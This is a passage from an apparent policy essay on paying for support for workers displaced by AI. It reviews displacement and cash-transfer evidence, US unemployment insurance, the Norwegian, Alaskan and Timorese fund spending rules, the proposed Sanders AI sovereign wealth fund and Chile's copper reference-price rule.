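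The evidence on AI is newer and thinner. Goldman found that, since 2025, job searches have lasted about a month longer for people who lost exposed jobs than for others who were laid off. A year after the layoff, when most states' benefits have run out, the share who were unemployed was also higher among people from exposed jobs, by roughly 10 percentage points. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger workers about three. Goldman calls these effects comparable in size to those of earlier technologies since 1979. Workers displaced by those technologies had slower real earnings growth for years. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology.

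Young people seem to suffer most in hiring, and older people after a layoff, so the essay in The Argument was right to doubt that anyone could predict which age group would need help.

It may still be possible to identify some vulnerable occupations in advance. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on their workers' savings, age, transferable skills and access to other jobs nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About 6.1 million workers are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Most of them are in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 percent are women. These figures support both waiting and acting early, because most exposed workers could probably manage while a government waited, but those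 who could not are easy enough to identify now, provided that the exposure scores are more accurate than the forecasts about radiologists.

None of these studies shows that earlier money would have prevented the losses. Displaced steelworkers' pay fell partly because their skills were worth less elsewhere, which money does not change. The better evidence on timing comes from help that was already in place when people lost their jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that training and other support under Trade Adjustment Assistance raised workers' wages and earnings over the following decade, though the effect on yearly earnings faded towards the end. Equitable Growth cites research in which longer unemployment benefits led to better job matches, particularly for women and less-educated workers. People decide whether to retrain and which job to take in the first months after a layoff.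 A programme that begins two years later can still pay them, but many will already have taken a worse job.

### How cash support affects work

One reason to wait is that generous payments may lead people to work less, with little to justify that loss if AI's effects turn out to be small. The best experiment on the question gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2026), Vivalt and colleagues report that the larger payment reduced recipients' work by one to two hours a week. It also reduced their individual yearly income, excluding the transfers, by roughly $1,500 to $2,000, or 13 to 18 cents for each extra dollar paid. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure,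 and the researchers found no improvement in job quality.

That cost would be large for a payment to everyone. But the recipients were aged 21 to 40, and most were not recovering from a layoff. When many people are competing for few vacancies, someone who works less also leaves an opening for someone else, so output would fall less than the experiment suggests.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had tracked it closely before the dividend began. Overall employment did not change, and part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent the money locally, which created enough jobs to offset any reduction in willingness to work.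 The Texas and Illinois experiment could not detect such an effect because it had too few recipients to affect a local economy. Its payments were also six to twelve times as large, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

Wage insurance does better in this respect because it pays only people who have taken a new job. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found the short-run gains in employment and earnings mentioned in the first section by comparing people just above and just below the American programme's minimum age. They calculate that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Dynan and colleagues say that a subsidy for lower-paid work might discourage people from looking for something better, but an earlier study they cite found no notable difference in long-run earnings.

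There is therefore a strong case for delaying a large unconditional payment, but only a weak one for delaying wage insurance. If AI displaces few people, few will claim wage insurance, and those who do will mostly be back at work. The main drawback of wage insurance is that it can be unfair, since two people in the same job at the same pay would take home different amounts if one of them used to earn more.

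### What unemployment insurance leaves out

A government that waits is relying on the programmes it already has, and the American ones provide limited support. Some states offer much less than the typical 26 weeks of unemployment benefits at half pay. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week, for 12 weeks. The office worker on $1,500 a week would have collected a total of $3,300 there instead of $19,500. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which also paid for up to three years of training, remains closed to newly laid-off workers. As a share of GDP, American public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies.

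Many unemployed people get no unemployment benefits. Only about 55 percent of applicants receive them, according to Fortune, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Of those who did not apply in 2022, 55 percent thought they were ineligible, for example because of how they had left their job or because they had not worked enough, and some of them were probably wrong. In Washington State, researchers working with the benefits agency contacted workers who had lost jobs but not claimed benefits. Stanford Impact Labs' *Why So Many Unemployed Workers Leave Benefits on the Table* reports that this low-cost outreach increased the number who received benefits and did not discourage work. Every state already collects the earnings records that such outreach requires.

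Other parts of the safety net have shrunk too. Equitable Growth points out that the 2025 budget law made deep cuts to food aid and to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which leaves families less to fall back on when they lose a wage. The federal taxes that support unemployment insurance have not changed since the 1980s, as Fortune (2026) notes. Employers pay the federal tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, and much of the revenue goes to running the state systems.

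### The test in 2020

State unemployment systems struggled with the sudden wave of claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March and early April 2020, new claims rose from under 300,000 a week to about 6 million within three weeks. Websites crashed and telephone lines jammed. The governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's benefits computers still used. States normally send the great majority of first payments within three weeks, but by the middle of 2020 they were sending only about half that quickly.

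Some in Congress wanted to replace each person's lost wages in full, but many states' computers could not calculate individual top-ups, so Congress gave everyone the same extra $600 a week. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) estimated that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned, and that the median worker could receive 145 percent of their old wage. Later research by the same economists found that the extra payments had only a small effect on how fast people returned to work. Even so, Congress had spent a great deal of money in a way few members would have chosen, because it had no better method available.

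The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2023 that fraud had also taken between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Much of the fraud was in the emergency programme for gig workers and the self-employed. States had to build that programme in weeks and at first paid many claimants based on the past earnings they reported, without requiring proof.

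NELP's *AI is New The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isnt* (2026), a brief from an American workers' rights group, cites 2020 as a reason not to wait until a crisis to start building income support systems. The essay in The Argument, which opposes special help for workers who lose jobs to AI, also calls for unemployment insurance to be ready for whoever needs it. Neither position depends on a forecast of how many jobs AI will take. The emergency programme for gig workers expired in September 2021, so if large numbers of them lost their income to AI next year, the states would have to build it again.

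## Saving first and spending only the return: Norway, Alaska and the proposed AI funds

Saving first means that the state acquires assets now and pays income support only from their returns. If the gain from AI never comes, the state has no debt to repay. If it comes late, the fund can pay support in the meantime. But this approach needs a lot of capital. At a real return of 3 percent, each dollar of yearly support requires about $33 in the fund. Paying $1,000 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans would take $11.3 trillion. The universal payment of $15,000 that Dynan and colleagues priced would take about $170 trillion, far more than all listed American companies are worth. Supporting fewer people takes less capital. A wage insurance programme costing $10 billion a year would need about $333 billion.

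Norway, Alaska and Timor-Leste built their funds from oil and gas, which their governments owned or taxed heavily. Supporters of an AI fund want the capital to come from AI companies instead. The oil funds are good evidence on how to spend from a fund, but much weaker evidence on how to build one without oil or gas revenue.

### Three spending rules

As before, F is the money in the fund, and V is the present value of revenue that has not arrived yet.

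Norway: yearly spending = 3% × F, on average over good and bad years

Alaska: yearly spending = 5% × the average of F over five earlier years

Timor-Leste: yearly spending = 3% × (F + V)

Norway's rule is the bird-in-hand rule with some freedom over timing. Timor-Leste's is close to the permanent-income rule, except that V excludes oil and gas fields without an approved development plan, even if they seem likely to be developed.

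Alaska's 5 percent is a share of the fund's market value, so it may be more or less than the fund earns. The trustees aim for a real return of 5 percent, partly by holding riskier assets than Norway does. If they earned only the 3 percent that Norway expects, the draw would slowly reduce the fund's real value. When the fund is growing, the draw is a little less than 5 percent of its current value, because the rule uses an average of past values. If the fund grows by 4 percent a year, the draw is about 4.5 percent of its current value.

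The three rules respond differently to a crash. Suppose a fund of 100 falls by 35 percent and then stays at 65.

| | Norway | Alaska | Timor-Leste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before the fall | 2.7 to 3 | 5 | 4.5, if V is 50 |
| Spending after the fall | Government cuts gradually to 1.95 or less | 5 for another year, then five equal cuts to 3.25 | 3.45 at the next calculation |
| Legal force | Political guideline | State law | Law that allows exceptions |

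Alaska's formula gives people who depend on the money the most warning. Each year's draw uses fund values up to the end of the year before last, so a crash in one year does not reduce the draw until two years later. The delay leads to some overspending. Between the crash and the last cut, the state in the example takes out about 5 more than 5 percent of the reduced fund would allow, an excess equal to 8 percent of what is left. In Timor-Leste, the oil in the ground makes the fall in spending smaller, because V does not drop when share prices do.

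### Norway's record

Norway's parliament agreed in 2001 that governments could spend the expected real return on the oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global. That return was originally estimated at 4 percent. The government has used 3 percent since the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. At the fund's present size, one percentage point is worth about 225 billion Norwegian kroner a year. The change required little adjustment because the government was already spending close to 3 percent.

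In an ordinary year the ministry aims lower still. It has estimated that spending 2.7 percent in normal times leads to a long-run average of 3 percent, because governments spend more in recessions and cut only gradually after the fund loses value.

The guideline has no legal force, but governments have followed it fairly well. They spent well over 4 percent in the first years, when the fund was small and share prices had just fallen. They went over the limit again in 2009, after the financial crisis, and in 2020, during the pandemic. They have recently stayed under it, spending 2.6 percent in 2025 and an estimated 2.7 percent in 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026).

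For 2027 the government proposed to spend NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7 percent of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). On 25 November the governing Labour Party reached a budget deal with three other parties that adds NOK 7.4 billion, which will help pay for cheaper dental care, monthly travel passes and nursery places (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). Labour still gives the withdrawal as 2.7 percent (Arbeiderpartiet, *Enighet om budsjett*), which is correct because the addition is only 0.03 percent of the fund. A government can therefore add billions of kroner without changing the rounded percentage.

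#### Unemployment benefits under the rule

Norway pays its citizens no dividend from its fund. The money goes into the ordinary budget and covers more than a quarter of it. Unemployment benefits were expected to cost about NOK 17 billion in 2026, roughly 3 percent of the fund money spent that year. If AI tripled that cost, the extra NOK 34 billion would be 0.15 percent of the fund, and total withdrawals would stay below 3 percent of the fund. A country with savings on this scale can afford to support displaced workers without knowing in advance who they will be.

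The rule also allows larger withdrawals from the fund in recessions. The 3 percent applies to the structural non-oil deficit, which is the budget gap without oil revenue, adjusted for the business cycle and some unusual items. If unemployment rises above its trend, the state pays more benefits and collects less tax, and the extra money it takes from the fund as a result doesn't count against the limit. The ministry adjusted for taxes and unemployment benefits by NOK 33.6 billion in 2024 and by NOK 13.6 billion for 2026. Lasting job losses from AI would be harder to exclude, because after some years the higher unemployment would become part of the trend and the ministry would have to count its full cost.

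Few countries could copy Norway quickly. Its fund received its first payment, just under NOK 2 billion, on 30 May 1996 (Tangen 2026, *The Finance Speech*). The fund is now worth more than $400,000 for each Norwegian, and much of that came from investment returns. The ministry expected the fund to gain NOK 4,700 billion between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026, with about 80 percent coming from returns, before allowing for inflation.

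### What a 35 percent fall would do

A larger fund makes the budget depend more on share prices. Norway's fund paid for 21.5 percent of government spending in 2024 and would pay for 26.8 percent under the 2026 budget proposal. The percentage withdrawn from the fund barely changed, because the fund had grown so much. The finance ministry acknowledges that a sudden and lasting fall in the fund's value would now do more damage than before.

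Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, estimates such falls in *Stress testing*. In its "AI correction" scenario, spending on AI fails to raise productivity and investors reduce their growth forecasts. Shares lose 53 percent of their value, while bonds gain 10 percent because central banks cut interest rates. The fund, with about 70 percent of its money in shares, loses 35 percent of its value. This loss is about NOK 7,400 billion, or nearly 13 years of withdrawals at the 2026 rate.

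The 35 percent loss is severe but has a near precedent. The fund's managers calculated that a repeat of the 2008–09 crisis would cut the value of the investments it held at the end of 2025 by 29.8 percent. In their worst hypothetical scenario, in which the world splits into hostile trading blocs, the fund would lose 37 percent, and bonds would fall as well. DW quotes a much smaller estimate for an AI correction, 18 percent, but that figure comes from the 2024 test. The 2025 test assumed a wider crash, after AI spending and the weight of a few large companies in the market had both grown.

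The proposed withdrawal of NOK 608.4 billion for 2027 implies a fund of about NOK 22,500 billion. After a 35 percent fall, the fund would be worth about NOK 14,650 billion, and the same withdrawal would be about 4.2 percent of it. To get back to 3 percent, the government would have to cut withdrawals to NOK 440 billion. That reduction of about NOK 170 billion is almost 8 percent of planned government spending in 2026. Spread over five years, the cut would be about NOK 34 billion a year.

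The guideline allows this kind of gradual cut, but how long a government could wait depends partly on its other income. Norway still receives money from oil and gas, while an AI fund might have no similar inflow. The ministry expected a net cash flow from petroleum of NOK 521 billion in 2026, more than the NOK 452 billion it planned to transfer from the fund to the budget. Without that inflow, a government that kept spending NOK 608.4 billion a year while the fund earned 3 percent would have about NOK 12,700 billion left after ten years, and the spending would then be 4.8 percent of the fund.

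#### How much of the fund depends on AI

The fund's dependence on AI is hard to measure with one number. Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings, but the share prices of many companies outside the technology sector also reflect the gains investors expect from AI. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, a letter to the ministry, warns that many of the largest companies depend on the same few things, including access to advanced chips and the return on AI infrastructure. It still advises against limiting the weight of any company, sector or country, partly because tighter limits on single companies would have lowered returns since 1994.

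The letter also looks at earlier periods when a few companies dominated the American stock market. Concentration peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and roughly a decade of weak returns followed each peak. But there are few such periods, and across the whole record, returns over the next ten years differed only modestly on average between periods of high and low concentration. This history is too limited to show that AI shares are overpriced.

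The past year has shown how much AI can move the fund. It earned NOK 1,753 billion in the first half of 2026, its highest return in kroner for any half-year and three times what the government will take out in the full year. Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reported this return and noted that the fund had done very well from the large AI companies and that its chief executive expected a fall in their shares to hit it hard. In the third quarter the fund lost 0.5 percent. Its shares rose slightly but its bonds lost 3.5 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026), so bonds do not always cushion the fund. By early November it had lost about 8 percent in a little over four months, mainly on American companies, as Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported. An 8 percent fall from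 the value implied by the 2027 budget would raise the agreed spending from 2.7 to about 3.0 percent of the fund, using up the whole margin for ordinary years before the year had started.

### Alaska's dispute over the dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution protects the principal, and the legislature can spend only the earnings, which sit in a separate reserve. For decades, oil taxes and royalties paid for public services, while the fund's earnings paid residents a yearly dividend. An old formula set the total dividend at roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings.

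This division ended when the oil price fell in 2014 and left the state budget short of money. In 2016, during a state recession, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending, so the governor could veto it. In 2018 the legislature began using the fund for public services as well and limited the yearly draw to 5.25 percent of the fund's average value, falling to 5 percent after three years.

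The legislature kept to that limit afterward. In 2021 it turned down a request from the next governor, Mike Dunleavy, to take about $3 billion more. But the 2018 law did not say how to divide the draw between dividends and services, and the old dividend formula remained law. Legislators have argued about the split every year since. The draw rose steadily, from about $3.1 billion in the 2022 fiscal year to about $3.8 billion in 2026, while the dividend ranged from $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, to $1,000 in 2025. The old formula would have paid more than $3,500 in 2025, which the state could not have afforded without large cuts to services or new taxes.

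The averaging therefore protected the treasury more than it protected households. A family's cheque depended on what was left after the state paid for schools and other services, and it halved in 2016, when many people needed the money. An AI dividend would face the same competition if the government came to rely on the fund for other spending. Writing the split between dividends and other spending into law at the start would help, but a legislature can usually change an ordinary law by majority vote, and Alaska's old formula was already law when the cheque was halved.

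Because the spendable reserve is separate from the protected principal, several years of poor returns could empty it while the principal still holds tens of billions of dollars. Services and dividends would then face the sudden cuts that the 5 percent rule was meant to prevent. The fund's trustees have asked for a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and include the 5 percent limit.

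### Timor-Leste and the oil still in the ground

Timor-Leste, a poor country of about 1.4 million people, set up its Petroleum Fund in 2005 and puts nearly all its oil and gas revenue into it. Each year the government calculates its "estimated sustainable income", which is 3 percent of the sum of the fund's balance and the present value of expected revenue. In the early years, the expected revenue from fields in production was large, so the country could start spending before the fund had grown.

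The government can take out more than the sustainable income if it explains to parliament why this is in the country's long-term interest. It has done so in most years since 2009, and in recent years it has taken out roughly twice the sustainable amount. The money pays for most government spending, including roads, electricity and pensions for veterans of the independence struggle. The extra spending can be sensible, since van der Ploeg and Venables' work supports early investment in poor countries. But because the government uses the exception in most years, the rule has limited spending very little.

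The last producing field closed in 2025, so V fell to zero and the rule became 3 percent of the fund alone. The fund held about $18 billion at the end of 2024. If it earns a real return of 3 percent and the government withdraws $1 billion a year, it will last about 26 years, or less if withdrawals grow.

Timor-Leste is counting on Greater Sunrise, a large gas field discovered in 1974. The spending formula leaves the field out because no one has approved a plan to develop it. This caution has served the country well, since including the field would have allowed even more spending based on gas that still has not been produced. But in 2019 the government used $650 million from the fund to buy a majority stake in the project, so part of its savings depended on the same uncertain gain. A treasury that invested its savings in AI companies in the hope of an AI boom would be taking a similar risk.

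AI revenue would be harder to include in V than revenue from a gas field, because nobody yet knows how much AI will earn or which country will tax the profits. Engineers can measure a gas field, and a contract fixes the state's share of the gas.

### The proposed American funds

The most detailed American proposal is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text Senator Sanders released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would give the federal government half of each company. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would apply only to the latter. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. Each year,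 Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value on payments to the public and on housing, health care and education.

Sanders expects first payments of about $1,000 per person a year. For 340 million people that is $340 billion, or 5 percent of $6.8 trillion. The companies together would therefore have to be worth nearly $14 trillion, and the payments would leave nothing from the yearly amount for housing or health care.

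A more basic problem with the payout is that the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders says the money would come from company dividends, but accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable. In recent years, large American companies have paid dividends of 1 to 2 percent of their market value, and the biggest technology companies less than 1 percent. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $68 billion a year, or $200 per person. For the fund to receive the full 5 percent, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders at that rate, about $680 billion a year in total, when most of the companies want cash for data centres.

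If the fund could sell shares, it could pay out 5 percent a year for a while, as Alaska does. But if the shares returned 3 percent a year after inflation, those payments would cut the fund's real value by about a third in twenty years. Norway's 3 percent rule would allow $204 billion a year, or $600 per person. If the same $204 billion went only to the 15 million people whom Goldman thinks AI could displace, each would receive $13,600. Paying everyone builds wider support, as it has in Alaska, but $600 is about 3 percent of the $19,500 that unemployment insurance pays a displaced office worker.

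Sanders's proposal would also give the government votes on company boards, so that it could block uses of AI that would eliminate many jobs. Boards would then have to choose between preventing job losses and collecting the profits that pay for the fund's support. Norway avoids this conflict by owning small stakes in thousands of companies abroad, and its fund may not hold more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any of them.

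OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published earlier in 2026, proposed a less intrusive "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. Roll Call reports that Sanders wants to go further by giving the public the power to refuse harmful developments. President Trump has also talked about giving the public a share in AI companies, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one way to spread the gains. Support for the general idea is therefore unusually broad, but its supporters disagree about who would give up the shares and who would vote them.

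### How the government could get the shares

A levy paid in shares would transfer wealth from existing owners. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has 1 billion shares, each worth $100. If it gives the government 1 billion new shares, the company is still worth $100 billion, but each share is now worth $50. This loss falls on the founders and on the pension funds and retirement accounts that own the other shares. Investors might also doubt that the tax would happen only once, and so demand a higher return before investing in the next AI company. If the law also applied to firms whose sales later passed $200 million, some would have a strong reason to stay just below that amount.

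American courts would also have to decide whether Congress can impose a share levy. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which makes such a tax nearly unworkable, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts only taxes on income. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on undistributed foreign profits but explicitly declined to rule on taxes on wealth or holdings. Supporters could describe the levy as an excise on the business of selling AI, a kind of tax the Court has long accepted.

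Opponents could also argue that the levy takes private property without compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. A levy on shares is closer to that case than a cash tax is, because the government would take a specific asset. The legal risk is considerable. If a government had already promised payments from the fund and then lost in court, it would have to find the money elsewhere.

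The government could acquire shares in safer ways, though each has drawbacks. It could buy them on the market. At a real interest rate of 2 percent and an expected real return on shares of 4 percent, a $1 trillion fund financed by borrowing would earn an average of about $20 billion a year after interest, but it would have large losses in some years. The government could also ask AI companies for shares in return for land, power connections or government contracts. In August 2025 the federal government received nearly 10 percent of Intel in exchange for grants and other support, most of which it had already promised. A cash tax on AI profits would raise fewer constitutional doubts, and the government could use the revenue to buy a diversified fund.

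### AI shares as insurance against displacement

The best argument for holding AI shares is that they may pay most when displacement is greatest. If AI replaces a large part of the workforce, the companies that supply it could become extremely profitable. A fund that owns their shares would then grow as tax revenue from wages fell, and the government could pay more support. A fund of government bonds would be worth no more in that case than in any other.

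Share prices may already include the expected gain, so a fund that buys shares now may earn nothing extra on average. Norges Bank's letter notes that American companies make up a larger part of the world's stock-market value than of its profits, because investors expect them to grow faster. The shares can still be worth buying as insurance, as long as they pay when money is needed most. How well they pay depends on how far the actual gain exceeds what investors expected.

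Suppose an AI share will be worth 6 if mass displacement happens and 1 if it does not. If we ignore interest and any payment for risk, the market price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance of mass displacement in the market's view | Price today | Money back per 1 invested, if displacement comes | Money back per 1 invested, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
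| 20 percent | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 percent | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 80 percent | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The average return is zero in every row. But a government that buys while investors think displacement is unlikely triples its money if displacement happens, while one that waits until investors expect it gains only 20 percent. AI shares are therefore useful insurance only if the state buys them early. Norges Bank's letter reports a total return of more than 70 percent on the fund's shares over the past three years, which suggests that share prices already reflect some of the surprise. A levy avoids this timing problem for the government because the existing owners have already paid for the shares.

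Shares in the leading AI companies could still fail to pay when displacement is high. Competition or open models might push the price of AI close to what it costs to run, so that the savings go to the firms that use AI and their customers. A bank that replaced half its clerks would gain while the company that supplied the software earned little. The value might also go to chipmakers, power companies or private firms abroad. A fund that owned shares across the whole market would profit in more of these cases. It would gain less than a fund of AI shares if a few AI companies took most of the profit, but it would not depend on picking them. Norway's fund already works this way, and in 2026 it has given a country with no large AI company a sizeable, if unreliable, share of the gains from the AI boom.

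The harder objection is that AI shares could crash. In the "AI correction" scenario, AI disappoints and probably replaces few workers, but the fall in share prices can still cause an ordinary recession. In the speech quoted by Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*, Tangen described a market that takes ten years to recover. Money from the fund would then fall sharply while tax revenue weakened and the cost of unemployment benefits rose. Holding AI shares would therefore help the state pay for unemployment caused by automation, but make it more exposed to unemployment caused by a crash in those shares.

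The two causes may also overlap. Goldman expects companies to put off many AI layoffs until the next recession. If so, the worst year for office workers could come when AI shares are at their lowest, even if AI eventually replaces as many people as its supporters predict and the shares later recover. A share bought for 100 that falls to 47 and then rises to 300 over fifteen years is a good investment, but the gain comes too late to help workers who need income in the second year.

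A fund could handle this by keeping part of its money in bonds, provided it was allowed to sell assets. Paying $19,500 each to 15 million displaced workers would cost $293 billion, about 4 percent of a $6.8 trillion fund. If the fund held only AI shares and they had fallen by 53 percent, it would have to sell about 9 percent of them to raise that sum. Under the Sanders bill it could not sell any, so support that year would have to come from the budget or from company dividends, which firms often cut in a recession. Bonds worth about $300 billion would cover the first wave and leave time for share prices to recover. They would give less protection in the stress scenarios where bonds also fall, but their largest loss in those scenarios is 15 percent, in the regional debt crisis, when shares lose 39 percent.

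## Spending on an independent estimate of lasting revenue: Chile's copper rule

A government that saves first can pay out very little until its fund has grown. If it follows an independent estimate instead, it can spend new revenue in the year it arrives, provided outside experts expect that revenue to last. It saves whatever they consider temporary and draws on the savings when revenue falls below the level they consider normal. The experts decide which revenue will last because ministers usually want to spend and may have left office by the time the money stops.

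Chile has budgeted this way since 2001. Copper is its main export, and the price can double or halve within a few years. Chile's rule lets the government spend copper revenue itself, unlike the bird-in-hand rule, but it ignores the value of copper still in the ground, unlike the permanent-income rule. It therefore limits the effect of price swings on spending but does not prepare for the mines running out. *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile* (Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto, 2021) calls it a partial application of permanent-income theory.

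### How a copper price becomes a spending limit

The rule sets a target for the structural balance, which is the government's budget balance after removing the effects of the business cycle and of temporary swings in commodity prices. The finance ministry calculates it using a reference price, which is the long-run price of copper, and trend GDP, which is what the economy outside mining would produce if it were neither booming nor in recession. It relies on panels of outside experts for both. A decree of July 2026, Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del balance estructural* (2026), sets out the current procedure.

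Each panel should have at least 20 members, who work unpaid and normally leave after six years. Politicians and most public employees cannot join. The Autonomous Fiscal Council, an independent body that has monitored the public finances since 2019, sends observers and checks the calculations.

Each member of the copper panel forecasts the average inflation-adjusted copper price on the London Metal Exchange for each of the next ten years. Dipres, the government's budget office, averages each member's ten figures, drops the highest and lowest of these averages, and averages the rest. It then publishes every forecast and the reasoning behind it, without naming the members.

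In 2026 the panel had 24 members, whose ten-year average forecasts ranged from $4.15 to $6.31 a pound, according to Dipres' *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026). The reference price, which excludes the highest and lowest averages, was $5.37. Including them would have lowered it by only about a cent, but excluding them keeps one extreme forecast from moving the result. If the highest average had been $12, the average of all 24 would have risen by 24 cents and the reference price would have stayed the same.

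The members reached their figures in different ways. One fitted a regression to world stocks, production and consumption. Another averaged the prices that mining companies had assumed in their project studies that year, and a third built a model from futures prices going back to 1959. The members of the trend GDP panel do less of the final calculation. They forecast output, unemployment and inflation for each quarter, and the ministry feeds the averages into a statistical model that estimates how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation.

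The ministry then recalculates revenue as if copper had sold at the reference price:

lasting copper revenue = revenue collected × (reference price / market price)^e

Here e is the percentage by which revenue rises when the copper price rises by 1 percent. The decree sets it at 1.17 for the taxes of ten large private mining companies and at 1.46 for the payments from state-owned Codelco. Both figures are above 1 because profits grow faster than the price when costs stay the same. Taxes from the rest of the economy get similar treatment, with trend and actual GDP in place of the two prices. The total is structural revenue, and the government's target then fixes what it can spend:

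spending limit = structural revenue + permitted structural deficit

Suppose the economy produces $400 billion a year, roughly the size of Chile's, and copper sells at $5.90 a pound. The government is allowed to run a structural deficit of 1.8 percent of GDP, Chile's target for 2027. The table uses invented revenue figures to compare the reference price of $5.37 with the $4.38 that the 2025 panel set, as reported in El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026). The 2024 panel had set the price at just over $4.

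| Billions of dollars | Collected, at $5.90 | Counted, at $4.38 | Counted, at $5.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private miners' taxes | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Codelco's payments | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| All other revenue, at trend | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Total revenue | 89.0 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Permitted deficit | | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Spending limit | | 93.4 | 95.2 |

The higher reference price adds $1.8 billion a year to the spending limit, even though the mines have not sold any more copper. That is close to the roughly $2 billion experts expected from the real change, according to *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz* (Alonso, 2026).

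A rule of thumb from Dipres, the budget office, gives a larger number. Using data from 2001 to 2025, Dipres estimated that each one-cent change in the reference price moved structural revenue by $34 million on average, so 99 cents would be worth about $3.4 billion. That figure comes from the method Chile used until July 2026, which counted far more of each cent as public revenue than the treasury received.

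A one-cent rise in the market price, by contrast, brings in cash. Dipres' *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (2026) estimates that it yields $26.4 million in taxes from the large private miners, about half in the same year and half in the next. If the reference price does not change, the formula treats nearly all of that money as temporary, so the government has to save it.

### Saving in the boom and paying out in 2009

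Copper rose from about $0.80 a pound in 2003 to more than $3 in 2006. The reference price rose far more slowly, to about $1 for the 2006 budget, so the formula classed most of the extra revenue as temporary. The government was also aiming for a structural surplus of 1 percent of GDP, partly to cover future pensions. In 2007 it ran an actual surplus of nearly 8 percent of GDP. It put the surpluses into two funds, one for pensions and one for stabilising the budget, and by the end of 2008 the stabilisation fund held about $20 billion.

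Fuentes and colleagues judge that the rule worked flawlessly in those years and protected the budget from political pressure to spend more. They also find that revenue growth has varied almost four times as much as spending growth since 2001.

When the copper price collapsed in late 2008, Chile had savings to spend. In January 2009 the government announced a stimulus of about $4 billion, nearly 3 percent of GDP. It included a cash payment of 40,000 pesos, roughly $65, for each dependant in low-income families. The government sent the money in March to people already on its family-benefit lists and repeated the payment later in the year. Over 2009 it took about $9 billion from the stabilisation fund to cover the stimulus and the fall in tax revenue. This is one of the closest precedents for income support paid from a saved windfall, and the help came quickly because the government had both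 the money and a list of recipients.

The stimulus also broke the rule. Andrés Velasco, the finance minister, lowered the target and changed the definition of the structural balance so that temporary tax cuts no longer counted against it. The next minister reversed the change in definition, but the budget never returned to its earlier position. Fuentes and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of an escape clause, a provision that sets out when a government may miss its target and how it must return to it. From 2011 to 2019 the target was a deficit of 1 to 1.8 percent of GDP. Gross debt rose from about 13 percent of GDP in 2013 to 26 percent in 2018 and 42 percent in 2025.

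### Who makes the forecasts

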